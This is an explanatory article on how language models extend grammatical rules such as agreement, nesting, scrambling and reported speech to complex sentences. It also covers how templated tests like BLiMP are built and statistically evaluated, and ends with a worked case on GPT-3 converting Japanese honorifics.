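# How Well Language Models Extend Grammatical Rules to Complex Sentences, and How Templated Tests Measure It

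## Grammatical rules, simple sentences and complex ones

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. These programs now write fluent prose in many languages, but that is weak evidence of how widely they can apply any one grammatical rule. A model may apply a rule correctly in short sentences but fail when a sentence contains another sentence, departs from the usual word order or quotes somebody.

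Linguists and computer scientists look for such failures with templates. A template is a sentence pattern with a fixed structure and a few slots, which researchers fill from word lists to produce hundreds of sentences. If a model does worse on a second template that uses the same words in a different structure, the difference in structure is the likely cause.

### One rule in an easy and a hard sentence

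English verbs in the present tense change with the number of their subject, as in "The cat meows" and "The cats meow". Linguists call this subject-verb agreement, and it is easy to get right in a three-word sentence. The same rule applies in "The cat that the dogs chase meows". The subject is the singular "cat", so the verb keeps its *-s*, even though the last noun before it is the plural "dogs".

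A learner who has seen only sentences like "The cat meows" could have learned either of two rules. The subject rule matches the verb to its subject. It depends on sentence structure, because finding the subject requires knowing that "the cat that the dogs chase" is a single unit with "cat" at its core, and that "dogs" belongs to a smaller unit inside it. The nearest-noun rule matches the verb to the closest noun on its left, which requires knowing only the word order. Both rules give "meows" in the simple sentence, but in the complex one the nearest-noun rule gives the incorrect "The cat that the dogs chase meow".

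A verb agrees with its subject no matter how many words separate them. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) starts with "The students submit a final project" and lengthens the subject by adding that the students are "enrolled in the program in the Department where my colleague teaches". The verb is still "submit", even though three singular nouns ("program", "Department" and "colleague") are now closer to it than "students" is.

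A complex sentence doesn't always show whether a model makes the verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) uses the example "the dog that chases the cat runs", where both nouns are singular, so either rule gives the right verb. To separate the rules, a sentence needs an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number. In *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (2023), Kuribayashi and Baldwin contrast "A girl with a hat walks", which fits both rules, with "Girls with a hat walk", which fits only the subject rule. They trained image-captioning models almost entirely on ambiguous sentences like the first. Early in training, when sentences with attractors were absent from the training data or very rare, the models scored below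 chance on them. A model with no rule would have scored at chance, so these models had apparently learned the nearest-noun rule first.

Agreement is one case of a general difficulty. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) point out in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* that any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, so how a learner handles a new sentence depends partly on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some rules over others. They tested this with English questions. "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" under either of two rules. A structural rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and a word-order rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. They trained small neural networks on questions that fit both rules and then gave them sentences like "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The structural rule yields "Do your zebras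 that don't dance chuckle?" and the word-order rule yields "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

One of their networks, a type widely used before the current generation of models, reproduced nearly every ordinary test sentence word for word. On the questions that could show which rule it had learned, it began with the correct auxiliary only about 1% of the time (both figures are medians over 100 training runs). Another type of network chose correctly 78% of the time after the same training. A network can therefore be nearly perfect on familiar structures and still have learned the wrong rule.

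Ordinary text does contain telling sentences, and Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tried to measure what they contribute. They used a parser, a program that works out sentence structure, to remove from Wikipedia text any sentences that were deeply nested or had a noun phrase between subject and verb. A small model that went through two rounds of training on the filtered English preferred the correct verb in 56.0% of test pairs, where guessing gives 50%. When telling sentences made up half of the first round, the figure rose to 61.5%. The gain was modest and the model was tiny by present standards, but the rest of the training was the same.

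### Clauses inside clauses

A clause is a group of words built around a verb, usually with its subject. "The cat meows" is a clause that can stand alone. A relative clause describes a noun. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023), a test of how models handle unfamiliar structures, includes the example "Emma saw the dog that Max held", in which "that Max held" describes "the dog". The verb "held" needs an object, but nothing follows it, so the reader has to understand "the dog" as the object. Linguists call the empty position after "held" a gap. English also allows the clause without "that", as in "the dog Max held".

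Clauses can nest inside one another in more than one way, with very different effects. In right-branching embedding, each new clause comes at the end of the one before, as in "Max knows that Mary knows that Emma cooks". Such a sentence can grow long and stay fairly easy to follow, because each subject gets its verb before the next clause begins. Even the nearest-noun rule, which matches each verb to the closest noun before it, gives the correct form of every verb in this example.

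Center embedding places a clause in the middle of another, so that material of the outer clause stands on both sides. "The cat that the dogs chase meows" is center-embedded once. Hardt (2025), in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, builds deeper examples by adding one relative clause at a time, without "that":

| Depth | Sentence | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The teacher the student saw is happy. | The student saw the teacher, who is happy. |
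| 2 | The teacher the student the driver hit saw is happy. | The driver hit the student, who saw the teacher, who is happy. |
| 3 | The teacher the student the driver the girl likes hit saw is happy. | The girl likes the driver, who hit the student, who saw the teacher, who is happy. |

Complex sentences also require remembering unfinished clauses. At the word "driver" in the depth-two sentence, three clauses have begun and none has its verb yet. The verbs then follow in the reverse order of their subjects, starting with the verb for "driver".

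A memory that works this way, last in and first out, is called a stack. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, added stacks to several kinds of neural network and trained them on the question task described above. In the best case, the network produced the entire question correctly for an average of 32% of the sentences that show which rule it learned, where earlier networks had typically got none right. A suitable memory evidently makes a network more likely to learn the structural rule, though even the best network still got most of these sentences wrong.

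Linguists distinguish *competence*, the grammar a speaker knows, from *performance*, how the speaker uses it under limits such as short-term memory. On this view, the depth-three sentence is grammatical English, but people lack the memory to follow it. Researchers disagree about whether the same distinction suits language models.

Studies count depth differently, so their figures may not be directly comparable. Hardt counts the clauses nested inside the main clause, as in the table. Li and colleagues attach their nested clauses to the object. In one of their examples of depth three, Emma buys "the dress that the store that the woman that Mike knew liked sold". This sentence has three relative clauses, but its depth would be two by Hardt's count, because the outermost one ends the sentence and only the other two sit in the middle of another clause.

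### Words out of their usual place

Scrambling is a change in the order of a verb's arguments, the phrases that name who acts and who or what is acted on, which leaves those roles as they were. It is a regular part of the grammar of Japanese, and has nothing to do with shuffling words at random. Asami, Naoe and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Processing of Word Order Permutations*, give this pair, both meaning "John pushed Mary":

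| Order | First phrase | Second phrase | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | John-ga (John, subject) | Mary-o (Mary, object) | osi-ta (pushed) |
| Scrambled | Mary-o (Mary, object) | John-ga (John, subject) | osi-ta (pushed) |

The endings *-ga* and *-o* mark who pushes and who is pushed, so Mary is still the one being pushed when the nouns swap places. In the usual analysis, the reader of the scrambled sentence has to keep "Mary-o" in mind until its original position, next to the verb, becomes clear.

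Here too, a learner could rely on word order instead of the real rule, ignoring the endings and taking the first noun as the one who acts, and nearly always be right. Imamura, Sato and Koizumi (2016), in *The Processing Cost of Scrambling and Topicalization in Japanese*, cite a count of four types of sentence with a subject, object and verb in Japanese novels. The subject came first in about 97% of these sentences, mostly with the topic marker *-wa* in place of *-ga*. The scrambled order in the table accounted for 1%. Such text gives a learner few chances to discover that the first-noun rule is wrong.

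### Other people's words

Direct speech quotes a person's exact words, while indirect speech reports them from the reporter's point of view. *The Influence of Direct and Indirect Speech on Mental Representations* illustrates the difference with "Joanne said: 'I went out for dinner last night'" and "Joanne said that she went out for dinner last night". In the second sentence, "I" becomes "she" because "I" would refer to the reporter.

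Quotation adds this shift of point of view, and it can coincide with nesting, since the quoted words are themselves a clause. In some languages the shift changes the form of the verb. Japanese, for example, has respectful verb forms. *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion* (Sekizawa and Yanaka, 2023) describes a speaker who owes respect to both Taro and Hanako, who are on equal terms with each other. If the speaker reports indirectly that Hanako said Taro came, "came" is the respectful *irasshatta*. Inside a direct quotation it is the plain *kita*, because Hanako would not use the respectful form for Taro. A rule based only on the speaker's relationship to Taro will therefore give the wrong form in the quotation.

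### New words and new structures

A sentence can be new to a model in two ways, and interpreting a test score depends on knowing which one applies. One way calls for lexical generalisation, which means handling a known word in a familiar structure where that word never appeared in training. Suppose the training examples include "Emma saw the dog" and "The cat ran", but "dog" occurs in them only as an object. "The dog ran" then tests lexical generalisation, because the model only needs to put another noun into a familiar pattern.

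Structural generalisation is handling a sentence structure that was absent from training, although all its parts were present. In Li and colleagues' example, the training sentences have relative clauses that describe objects but never subjects, as in "Emma saw the dog that Max held". The test sentence, "The dog that Max saw ran", fits no single pattern from training, so the model has to combine a familiar relative clause with a familiar subject position. Nesting clauses more deeply than any training sentence does is also structural generalisation. So is the question task of McCoy and colleagues, because in training the networks never had to form a question from a sentence with a relative clause on its subject.

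Lexical tests are useful, but they do little to distinguish the nearest-noun rule from the subject rule. "The ferret meows" is equally easy for a model with either rule, however rare the word "ferret" was in its training.

### How a model comes by its rules

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, over a large body of text, so that the word that actually comes next receives a higher probability. Nobody supplies a rule of agreement. If the model ends up with one, it does so because the rule helps to predict verbs. The same probabilities give a score for a whole sentence, by multiplication:

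P(The cat meows) = P(The) × P(cat | The) × P(meows | The cat)

The vertical bar means "given". Kuribayashi and Baldwin determine which rule a model follows by comparing this product for two captions that differ only in the verb, such as "two red rectangles with a black circle play soccer" and the same caption with "plays".

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of one task. It changes the model's parameters and may need only a few examples. Sekizawa and Yanaka fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on sets of 117 and 273 examples of converting Japanese sentences to the proper level of respect. Prompting does not change the parameters. The researcher describes the task in the model's input and reads the reply. In few-shot prompting, the input also contains some solved examples. Hardt used up to thirty, always at the same depth of embedding as the test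 sentence.

The choice of method affects what counts as a new structure. Researchers who fine-tune or prompt a model choose the structures in their own examples, but they seldom know what was in the model's original training data. McCoy and colleagues could be sure that their networks had never seen the diagnostic questions, because they trained them from scratch on sentences with a 75-word vocabulary.

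## How test items are built from templates

A few dozen words are enough for a large test, because the number of possible sentences grows much faster than the number of words. The invented test below has only fifteen words in its lists but yields 630 sentences. That number can be misleading, because all 630 sentences have the same structure.

### From a rule to 630 sentences

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model connects a verb to its own subject when a relative clause stands between them. A suitable pattern is "The [noun 1] that the [noun 2] [transitive verb] [intransitive verb]", as in "The nurse that the pilot thanked smiled". The brackets are the slots, and each slot draws on a list:

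| Slot | Words allowed |
|---|---|
| Noun 1 and noun 2 | nurse, pilot, farmer, singer, lawyer, painter, waiter |
| Transitive verb | thanked, admired, greeted, blamed, hired |
| Intransitive verb | smiled, yawned, sneezed |

Transitive and intransitive verbs need separate lists because only transitive verbs take an object. Swapping the verbs would give "The nurse that the pilot smiled thanked", which is ungrammatical. All eight verbs are in the past tense, where their form is the same for singular and plural subjects, so a model cannot use agreement to find the answer. To test agreement, the researcher would use the present tense, mix singular and plural nouns, and make the last verb agree in number with noun 1.

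A noun also may not occur twice in a sentence. In "The nurse that the nurse thanked smiled", a model that picked the wrong nurse would still correctly answer "Who smiled?" with "the nurse".

Published tests use many more constraints. *ZhoBLiMP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a test of Chinese grammar, has four kinds of rule for filling a position. The position can take any word with certain properties, a fixed word, a ready-made phrase that may contain further phrases, or a word that must agree or disagree with another position in one property. The last kind is useful for making minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect, so that one is grammatical and the other is not. For example, matching the pronoun to the gender of "Mr. Wang" produces "Mr. Wang likes himself", while mismatching them produces the ungrammatical "Mr. Wang likes herself". In Sekizawa and Yanaka's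 Japanese templates, the verb must also fit the speaker's relationship to the people in the sentence.

The correct answers come from the same pattern. For "Who smiled?" the answer is whatever word fills noun 1, and for "Who thanked somebody?" it is whatever word fills noun 2. The researcher writes these rules once, and the computer applies them to every sentence. This prevents occasional errors in individual answers, but a mistake in a rule makes the answer wrong for every item that uses it.

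Sometimes the answer also depends on a convention. "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the mat" is ambiguous because the mat may be where the bottle stands or where Ava saw the ball. Li and colleagues always count the first reading as correct, and their training examples follow the same convention. Without such examples, a model could be marked wrong for a valid reading.

Filling the slots is then a matter of multiplication. There are seven choices for noun 1, six for noun 2 (because of the ban on repeats), five for the transitive verb and three for the intransitive verb:

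7 × 6 × 5 × 3 = 630

One more nested clause gives sentences like "The nurse that the pilot that the singer hired thanked smiled". It adds a noun and a transitive verb, and if the verbs may not repeat either, the count rises to

7 × 6 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 12,600

Before using the 630 sentences, the researcher should look for shortcuts. The nearest-noun rule fails on "Who smiled?", because the noun closest to "smiled" is "pilot". But the right answer is always the first noun in the sentence, so a model that picks the first noun would score 100%. A second template solves this problem. It uses the same words and also yields 630 sentences, such as "The pilot thanked the nurse that smiled", but the answer to the same question is now the last noun, so the first-noun rule always fails.

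*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) found the same weakness in *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a widely used set of English minimal pairs. BLiMP has six templates for subject-verb agreement. The subject is right next to the verb in four of them and is always the first noun in the other two, so the rule "agree with the first noun" solves all six.

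### Checking the sentences

The last step is to have people judge a sample. Warstadt and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs from each template and showed five of those pairs to twenty native speakers of English, who chose the acceptable sentence in each pair. They kept a template only if the majority choice matched the intended answer on at least four of the five pairs. Two templates failed, and for the 67 that remained, the majority agreed with the intended answers 96.4% of the time. Liu and colleagues did a similar check with fifty speakers of Chinese and found 94.6% agreement.

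A sample of five pairs in a thousand can reveal a faulty template because the fault will show up in most of the pairs. It is less likely to reveal one bad entry in the BLiMP vocabulary, which has more than 3,000 entries.

Odd meanings are harder to remove. Warstadt and colleagues labelled each word with grammatical and semantic properties to keep out nonsense, but still got sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers". They argue that this does no harm because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in their probability must come from the grammar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues doubt this, citing evidence that implausible meanings may affect people's judgments of grammar even when they choose between two sentences. They ask how anyone could rule out a similar effect in models. Li and colleagues accept oddities like a house in a bottle because, in their view,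 structure alone should determine the logical form, a formal notation of who did what to whom. But they concede that such sentences may affect models that have already learned from ordinary text. Warstadt and colleagues' argument holds only if oddness lowers the probability of both sentences by the same proportion, which needs to be tested.

### How much 400 items can show

A test with hundreds of items from a single template measures quite precisely how well a model handles that template. It shows much less about how well the model handles nested clauses in general, because a model that gets one item right will probably get the others right too.

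Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household. They correct for it with a quantity called the design effect, which converts the actual number of observations into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of items, m is the number of items per template, and r is the correlation between items from the same template. If r is 0, the items are independent and each counts in full. If r is 1, a model gets all of a template's items right or all of them wrong, so each template counts as one item.

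If a test has 400 items, ten from each of 40 templates, and the correlation r between results on items from the same template is 0.5, the effective sample size is 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 73. For a model that scores 80%, the 95% margin of error is then about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 if all 400 items were independent. The difference between that score and another model's 86% could easily be due to chance.

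Generating more sentences from the same templates hardly helps. With 100 items per template, the test has 4,000 items, but its effective size only rises from 73 to 79 and cannot exceed 80 however many items are added. A test with one item from each of 400 different templates would have an effective size of 400. The value of 0.5 for r is only an illustration, and a researcher would have to estimate r from the models' actual answers. The formula also does not account for the words that items from different templates often share, which may reduce the effective size further.

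Warstadt and colleagues assumed that 1,000 pairs per template would be enough to limit random noise. This is reasonable for the score on one template, but having many pairs doesn't make up for having few different structures. Their templates do allow some variety, since the program can choose among verbs that need different kinds of phrases after them.

Many templates are also too easy to reveal much about grammar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained very simple models that predict each word, or each part of speech, from the four before it. They compared these with BabyBERTa, a small neural model trained on the same child-directed speech. On Zorro, a simplified relative of BLiMP, at least one of the simple models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of 23 templates, though BabyBERTa averaged 79% against 63% for the simple word model. A high score on a template is little evidence of structural knowledge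 if a model limited to five words at a time also does well on it.

### Generating a sentence and its meaning together

A flat template needs a new pattern for each additional nested clause. A grammar avoids this with rules that can apply inside their own output. A synchronous grammar builds two things at once, such as a sentence and its meaning, or a sentence and its translation. Each rule has two sides, and *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) explains that matching index numbers link the corresponding parts. A rule that replaces a part on one side also replaces the linked part on the other.

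The toy grammar below generates the sentences in the invented test. NP stands for noun phrase, N for noun, VT for transitive verb and VI for intransitive verb. Words in the meaning notation are written in capitals.

| Rule | What it expands | Sentence side | Meaning side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sentence | NP₁ VI₂ | VI₂(NP₁) |
| B | NP | the N₁ | N₁ |
| C | NP | the N₁ that NP₂ VT₃ | N₁[VT₃ by NP₂] |

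Further rules pair each English word with its counterpart in the notation, such as "nurse" with NURSE. The derivation then goes as follows:

| Step | Sentence so far | Meaning so far |
|---|---|---|
| Apply A, choose "smiled" | NP smiled | SMILED(NP) |
| Apply C, choose "nurse" and "thanked" | the nurse that NP thanked smiled | SMILED(NURSE[THANKED by NP]) |
| Apply B, choose "pilot" | the nurse that the pilot thanked smiled | SMILED(NURSE[THANKED by PILOT]) |

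To nest another clause, the program applies rule C again in the last step, before finishing with rule B. This could give "the nurse that the pilot that the singer hired thanked smiled", with the meaning SMILED(NURSE[THANKED by PILOT[HIRED by SINGER]]). The same three rules produce sentences of every depth, and each sentence comes with its correct answer.

Such a grammar cannot ban repeated nouns by itself, because it chooses each word independently. The ban matters here too, since SMILED(NURSE[THANKED by NURSE]) could describe two nurses or one who thanked herself. Li and colleagues, who generate their sentences and logical forms with a synchronous grammar, have a similar problem. In their simpler notation, "A cat wanted to sleep" would look the same as a sentence in which the cat wants a different cat to sleep. They exclude sentences with repeated nouns so that a program can safely convert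 this notation into their final one, which gives every person, thing and event its own label. They wrote a separate grammar for each kind of unfamiliar structure in their test.

*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) uses the method for translation. One of its small examples pairs "I open the box" with the Japanese "watashi wa hako wo akemasu". A single rule puts the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese.

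The actual tests used two invented languages, vocabulary included, so the words could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each prompt gave the model the whole grammar and a sentence to translate, and nested clauses made the sentences longer. GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell as grammar size or sentence length increased. A different word order in the target language had almost no effect.

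Because the grammar supplied the exact translation, they could also test the usual measures of translation quality, which count how much of the output overlaps with a reference translation. These measures made the models look much better than they were.

### Taking sentences from existing text

Researchers can also do without templates. They may take sentences from a corpus, a large collection of text, or compose a smaller set by hand around a carefully planned contrast. The methods have different strengths:

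| | Templates and grammars | Sentences from a corpus | Sets planned by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Structure and words are both under control | Sentences differ in many ways at once | High, because experts plan each contrast |
| Naturalness | Often odd in meaning | Natural, except for any word the researchers change | Good at first, but automatic variations can be odd |
| Rare structures | As many examples as needed | Only what people write and a program can find | Possible, but slow to produce |
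| Languages | New word lists and patterns for each language | Many at once, if annotated text exists | Usually few |

Corpora are the best source for covering many languages. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) made 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages without writing any sentence patterns. They started from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts labelled with grammatical relations. Their program finds a verb with a labelled noun subject and replaces the verb with another of its forms from a table, so that "The boy walks" becomes "The boy walk".

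The altered sentence must be ungrammatical, and whether it is depends on the language. In Turkish, the verb in "The boys walk" can be plural, but the singular is also correct and more common. A model that preferred the singular would be marked wrong for choosing a correct sentence. The program therefore counts how often subjects and verbs match in each language. When a plural subject comes before its verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% in Turkish. The researchers drop a type of agreement if its match rate is significantly below 90%, and keep the uncertain cases.

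This left 1.4 million pairs. Most were probably easy, because in ordinary text the subject and verb are rarely far apart or separated by misleading nouns. The program therefore takes at most 100 pairs for each combination of conditions and favours those with rare features.

Covering 101 languages required compromises. The pairs test only agreement, and the researchers could only spot-check the results because a full check would have cost too much. Most of the languages are also Indo-European, partly because most of the source texts are.

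Corpora are less useful for testing deep nesting. Li and colleagues cite research showing that center embedding in natural language rarely goes beyond two levels, so a test of four or five levels has to use made-up sentences.

Even common kinds of nesting are hard to find automatically. Carslaw, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Extraction of Clausal Embedding Based on Large-Scale English Text Data*, built a tool that finds clauses like the one in "Mary hopes that John likes chocolate", where the nested clause completes the meaning of "hopes". A relative clause can look very similar, as in "Mary saw a man that John mentioned". The tool therefore parses the sentence into a tree and moves upward from the nested clause. It keeps the clause if it reaches a verb phrase first, and rejects it as a relative clause if it reaches a noun phrase first.

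On sentences that the researchers had labelled by hand, about 90% of the clauses the parser-based tool reported were correct, compared with 54% for a simpler tool that matched words in sequence. The parser-based tool found 94% of the clauses in sentences with only one, but 83% in sentences with several, which are the sentences a test of nesting needs.

The researchers ran the tool on part of Dolma, a corpus of three trillion English tokens (words and pieces of words), and found nearly 29 million clauses. Only about 1.3% were of the "whether" type, as in "Mary wondered whether John liked chocolate". A template can produce any number of these clauses, so its output doesn't show how rare they are in the corpus.

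Real text can also contradict the assumptions behind a template. Linguists have generally held that expressions like "be surprised" cannot take a "whether" clause, so a researcher might leave this combination out or mark it as ungrammatical. Most apparent counterexamples in Dolma were errors by the tool, but a few seemed genuine. For example, at least two of the three native speakers among the researchers accepted "You might be surprised about whether there's hope for future shooters".

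### Planning a set by hand

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, model their tests on experiments on human reading. Each test typically has only 20 to 30 items, but each item comes in several versions. One begins "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Readers stumble at "found" because they have taken "kicked" as the main verb, when it means "who was kicked". Other versions add "who was", replace "kicked" with "forgotten", or do both. Since "forgotten" cannot be the main verb, it should cause less trouble. A model passes if "found" is more predictable to it after either change alone, and if adding "who was" increases that predictability more with "kicked" than with "forgotten". Assigning lower probabilities to long sentences or rare words is not enough to produce this pattern.

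Merlo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbird Language Matrices*, turn the template itself into the problem. They borrow the format of an intelligence test in which people choose the missing picture in a sequence. The model sees seven sentences and has to choose the eighth. In one puzzle, the sentences are about broken computers, and the nouns change between singular and plural:

| Sentence | Subject: "computer" | Next noun: "program" | Next noun: "experiment" | Verb |
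|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | singular | singular | absent | is |
| 2 | plural | singular | absent | are |
| 3 | singular | plural | absent | is |
| 4 | plural | plural | absent | are |
| 5 | singular | singular | singular | is |
| 6 | plural | singular | singular | are |
| 7 | singular | plural | singular | is |
| 8 | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The correct answer is "The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken". Each wrong answer breaks a particular rule, a principle that Merlo, Samo and colleagues set out formally in *Building structured synthetic datasets*. Some have the wrong verb form. Others are grammatical but do not continue the sequence, for instance because they have "experiments" instead of "experiment". A model's wrong choices show whether it had trouble with agreement or with the pattern of the sequence. But a low overall score does not prove that a model lacks the grammatical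 rule, because it may know the rule and miss the pattern.

For the agreement puzzles, the researchers started with French sentences from an earlier experiment on people, and speakers of English, Italian and Romanian produced versions in those languages. A language model then suggested replacements for individual words, and the researchers checked its suggestions by hand. They also made harder puzzles, in which the words change from one sentence to the next while the pattern stays the same.

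In another set about verbs of motion, the automatic suggestions led to sentences like "The numbers rolled into a pillow". Two judges gave that sentence full marks for grammar and the lowest mark for plausibility.

Expert work of this kind is slow, but so is writing good templates. Eight linguists spent about two months on the templates and vocabulary for Liu and colleagues' Chinese test. They could have saved time by translating an English word list or editing sentences from an annotated Chinese corpus, the methods used for two earlier tests. But the translated list had produced unnatural sentences, and the corpus-based test lacked two important Chinese constructions, including the passive.

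## A worked case: Japanese honorifics in scrambled, nested and quoted sentences

Japanese verbs can change form to show respect for the people in a sentence. To choose the right form, a speaker has to work out from the grammar who acts on whom and know the social relationships between those people. In 2023, Sekizawa and Yanaka tested whether GPT-3 could learn to do this from one-clause sentences and apply it to sentences with scrambled word order, nested clauses or reported speech. Later models have superseded GPT-3, so its scores are now only of historical interest. But the published figures are detailed enough to calculate which kind of complexity caused most of the difficulty, and the answer differs from the one in the paper's abstract.

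### How Japanese verbs show respect

The test covers two kinds of honorific. A subject honorific shows respect for the person who acts, so when a teacher praises Hanako, *hometa* (praised) becomes *homete-irasshatta*. An object honorific shows deference to the person the action is directed at, so when the speaker visits a teacher, *tazuneru* (visit) becomes *ukagau*. Someone who confuses the two people, or the two kinds of honorific, honours the wrong person.

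*J-UNIMORPH* (Matsuzaki, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of Japanese verb forms, describes the usual patterns. Most verbs form the subject honorific by adding *o-* before the verb and *-ninaru* after it, so *au* (meet) becomes *o-ai-ninaru*. The object honorific uses *-suru* instead of *-ninaru*. Some common verbs change to a different word. *Iku* (go) becomes *irassharu* when a respected person goes, and *ukagau*, *mairu* or *agaru* in the humble form. Because a verb can have several correct forms, Sekizawa and Yanaka graded the answers by hand and accepted any correct form.

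Japanese also has a polite form, which ends in *-masu* and shows respect to the listener, whoever the sentence is about. Many of GPT-3's answers used this form, although the test did not call for it.

### The conversion task

Each problem consists of a statement about social relationships and a sentence whose verb forms are wrong or not respectful enough. The model must return the sentence with the proper forms. For example, if the speaker uses honorifics for Tanaka and the sentence is "Tanaka receives", the verb *uketoru* should become *o-uketori-ni-naru*. If the speaker and the other person are colleagues on casual terms, a plain verb should stay as it is, so a model can't solve every problem by adding honorifics.

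Ordinary Japanese text would be a poor source of such problems because speakers often leave out the people involved. Sekizawa and Yanaka give the example of a boss who asks whether there are any snacks left. A junior colleague replies that the snacks are finished, using an object honorific for "had" and naming nobody. The reply could mean "I had them" or "we had them", and the honorific could show deference to the boss or to another senior person who provided the snacks. A template avoids this uncertainty by naming everybody.

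A graduate student with a background in linguistics wrote the 39 templates in consultation with a researcher. Each template has three parts. The relationship template ranks the people, as in "speaker=actor<target", meaning the speaker and the actor use no honorifics for each other but both use them for the target. The sentence template has slots for names and verbs. The third part gives the honorific, if any, that each verb needs. A program filled the slots with 23 everyday verbs and the 19 most common family names in Japan. The verb list leaves out verbs like *nusumu* (steal), since people don't usually apply honorifics to disrespectful acts.

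A single ranking is a simplification, because the right form can depend on who is listening. Matsuzaki and colleagues point out that employees talking to customers use humble forms even for their own superiors. The problems specify for whom the speaker uses honorifics, so they test whether a model can apply a stated relationship, not whether it can infer one from a real situation.

### One sentence of each structure

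These are correct answers from the published examples. The particle *ga* marks the subject, *ni* marks the recipient, and *to* marks the end of reported speech.

| Structure | Who owes respect | Correct sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The speaker and Kimura, to Takahashi | Takahashi-kyoju ga Kimura ni o-ai-ninaru | Professor Takahashi meets Kimura. |
| Scrambled | Nobody | Kimura ni Yamamoto ga kanshasuru | Yamamoto thanks Kimura. |
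| Center-embedded, direct speech | Nobody | Itoh ga "Matsumoto ga iku" to iu | Itoh says, "Matsumoto goes." |
| Scrambled, direct speech | The speaker, to both others; Kimura, to Kato | "Kimura-sensei ga uketoru" to Kato-hakase ga o-kangae-ninaru | Kato thinks, "Kimura will receive it." |
| Scrambled, indirect speech | The same | Kimura-sensei ga o-uketori-ninaru to Kato-hakase ga o-kangae-ninaru | Kato thinks that Kimura will receive it. |

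In the simple sentence, a model has to find the noun marked with *ga*, check whether the speaker owes that person respect, and choose the verb form to match. Takahashi is both the first noun and the subject, so the first-noun rule also gives the right form.

The scrambled sentence puts the person being thanked first, so a model that took the first noun as the actor would treat Kimura as the one doing the thanking. It would still give the right answer here, because nobody owes anybody respect and the verb is plain either way. Scrambling can expose the first-noun rule only when the speaker owes respect to one of the two people and not the other. The study gives a single score for all the relationships, so it is unclear how many of its scrambled items could expose the rule.

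The third sentence is center-embedded in Japanese, though its English translation is not. A Japanese verb ends its clause, so the quotation normally comes between "Itoh" and "says". Moving the quotation to the front, as in the last two sentences, removes the nesting. Sekizawa and Yanaka note that no item has both scrambling and center embedding.

### Whose relationships decide the verb

The last two sentences in the table differ only in the quotation marks and the form of "receive". As in the example of Taro and Hanako in the first section, the form of the verb depends on the quoted person's relationships in a direct quotation and on the speaker's in indirect speech. Kato ranks above Kimura, so the quotation uses the plain *uketoru*, but the speaker respects Kimura, so the indirect version uses *o-uketori-ninaru*. "Thinks" is respectful in both sentences because it is always the speaker's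 word.

Whether the quotation marks make a difference depends on the people involved. Applying the rule to the four possible cases gives the following forms for the reported verb:

| Who owes respect to the person in the reported clause | In direct speech | In indirect speech |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the speaker nor the quoted person | plain | plain |
| Both | respectful | respectful |
| Only the speaker | plain | respectful |
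| Only the quoted person | respectful | plain |

Only the last two cases can show whether a model distinguishes direct from indirect speech. "Itoh says, 'Matsumoto goes'" belongs to the first case, so a model that ignored quotation marks would get it right. The published score for direct speech does not separate the cases.

### The scores

Sekizawa and Yanaka fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3, one on 117 problems and the other on 273. All of these were simple, meaning that they had one clause and the usual word order. For comparison, they also prompted a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. This prompt described the task but contained no solved examples. There were 108 simple and 408 complex test items, with the same vocabulary as the training problems. The scores are the proportions of correct answers:

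| Model | Simple | Center embedding | Scrambling | Indirect speech | Direct speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 117 problems | .889 | .230 | .297 | .081 | .368 |
| Fine-tuned on 273 problems | .990 | .326 | .452 | .231 | .293 |
| Prompted without examples | .212 | .115 | .174 | .168 | .100 |

The prompted model's scores are weak evidence of how well it handles sentence structure. It almost always changed plain verbs into polite ones, such as *-suru* into *-shimasu*. The prompt used the phrase "the proper honorific sentence", which Sekizawa and Yanaka acknowledge could include polite forms, so the model was probably not doing the intended task. Even on simple sentences, it failed four times out of five.

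The fine-tuned models clearly learned the task on simple sentences. The model trained on the larger set got 107 of the 108 simple sentences right but scored below one half on every complex structure.

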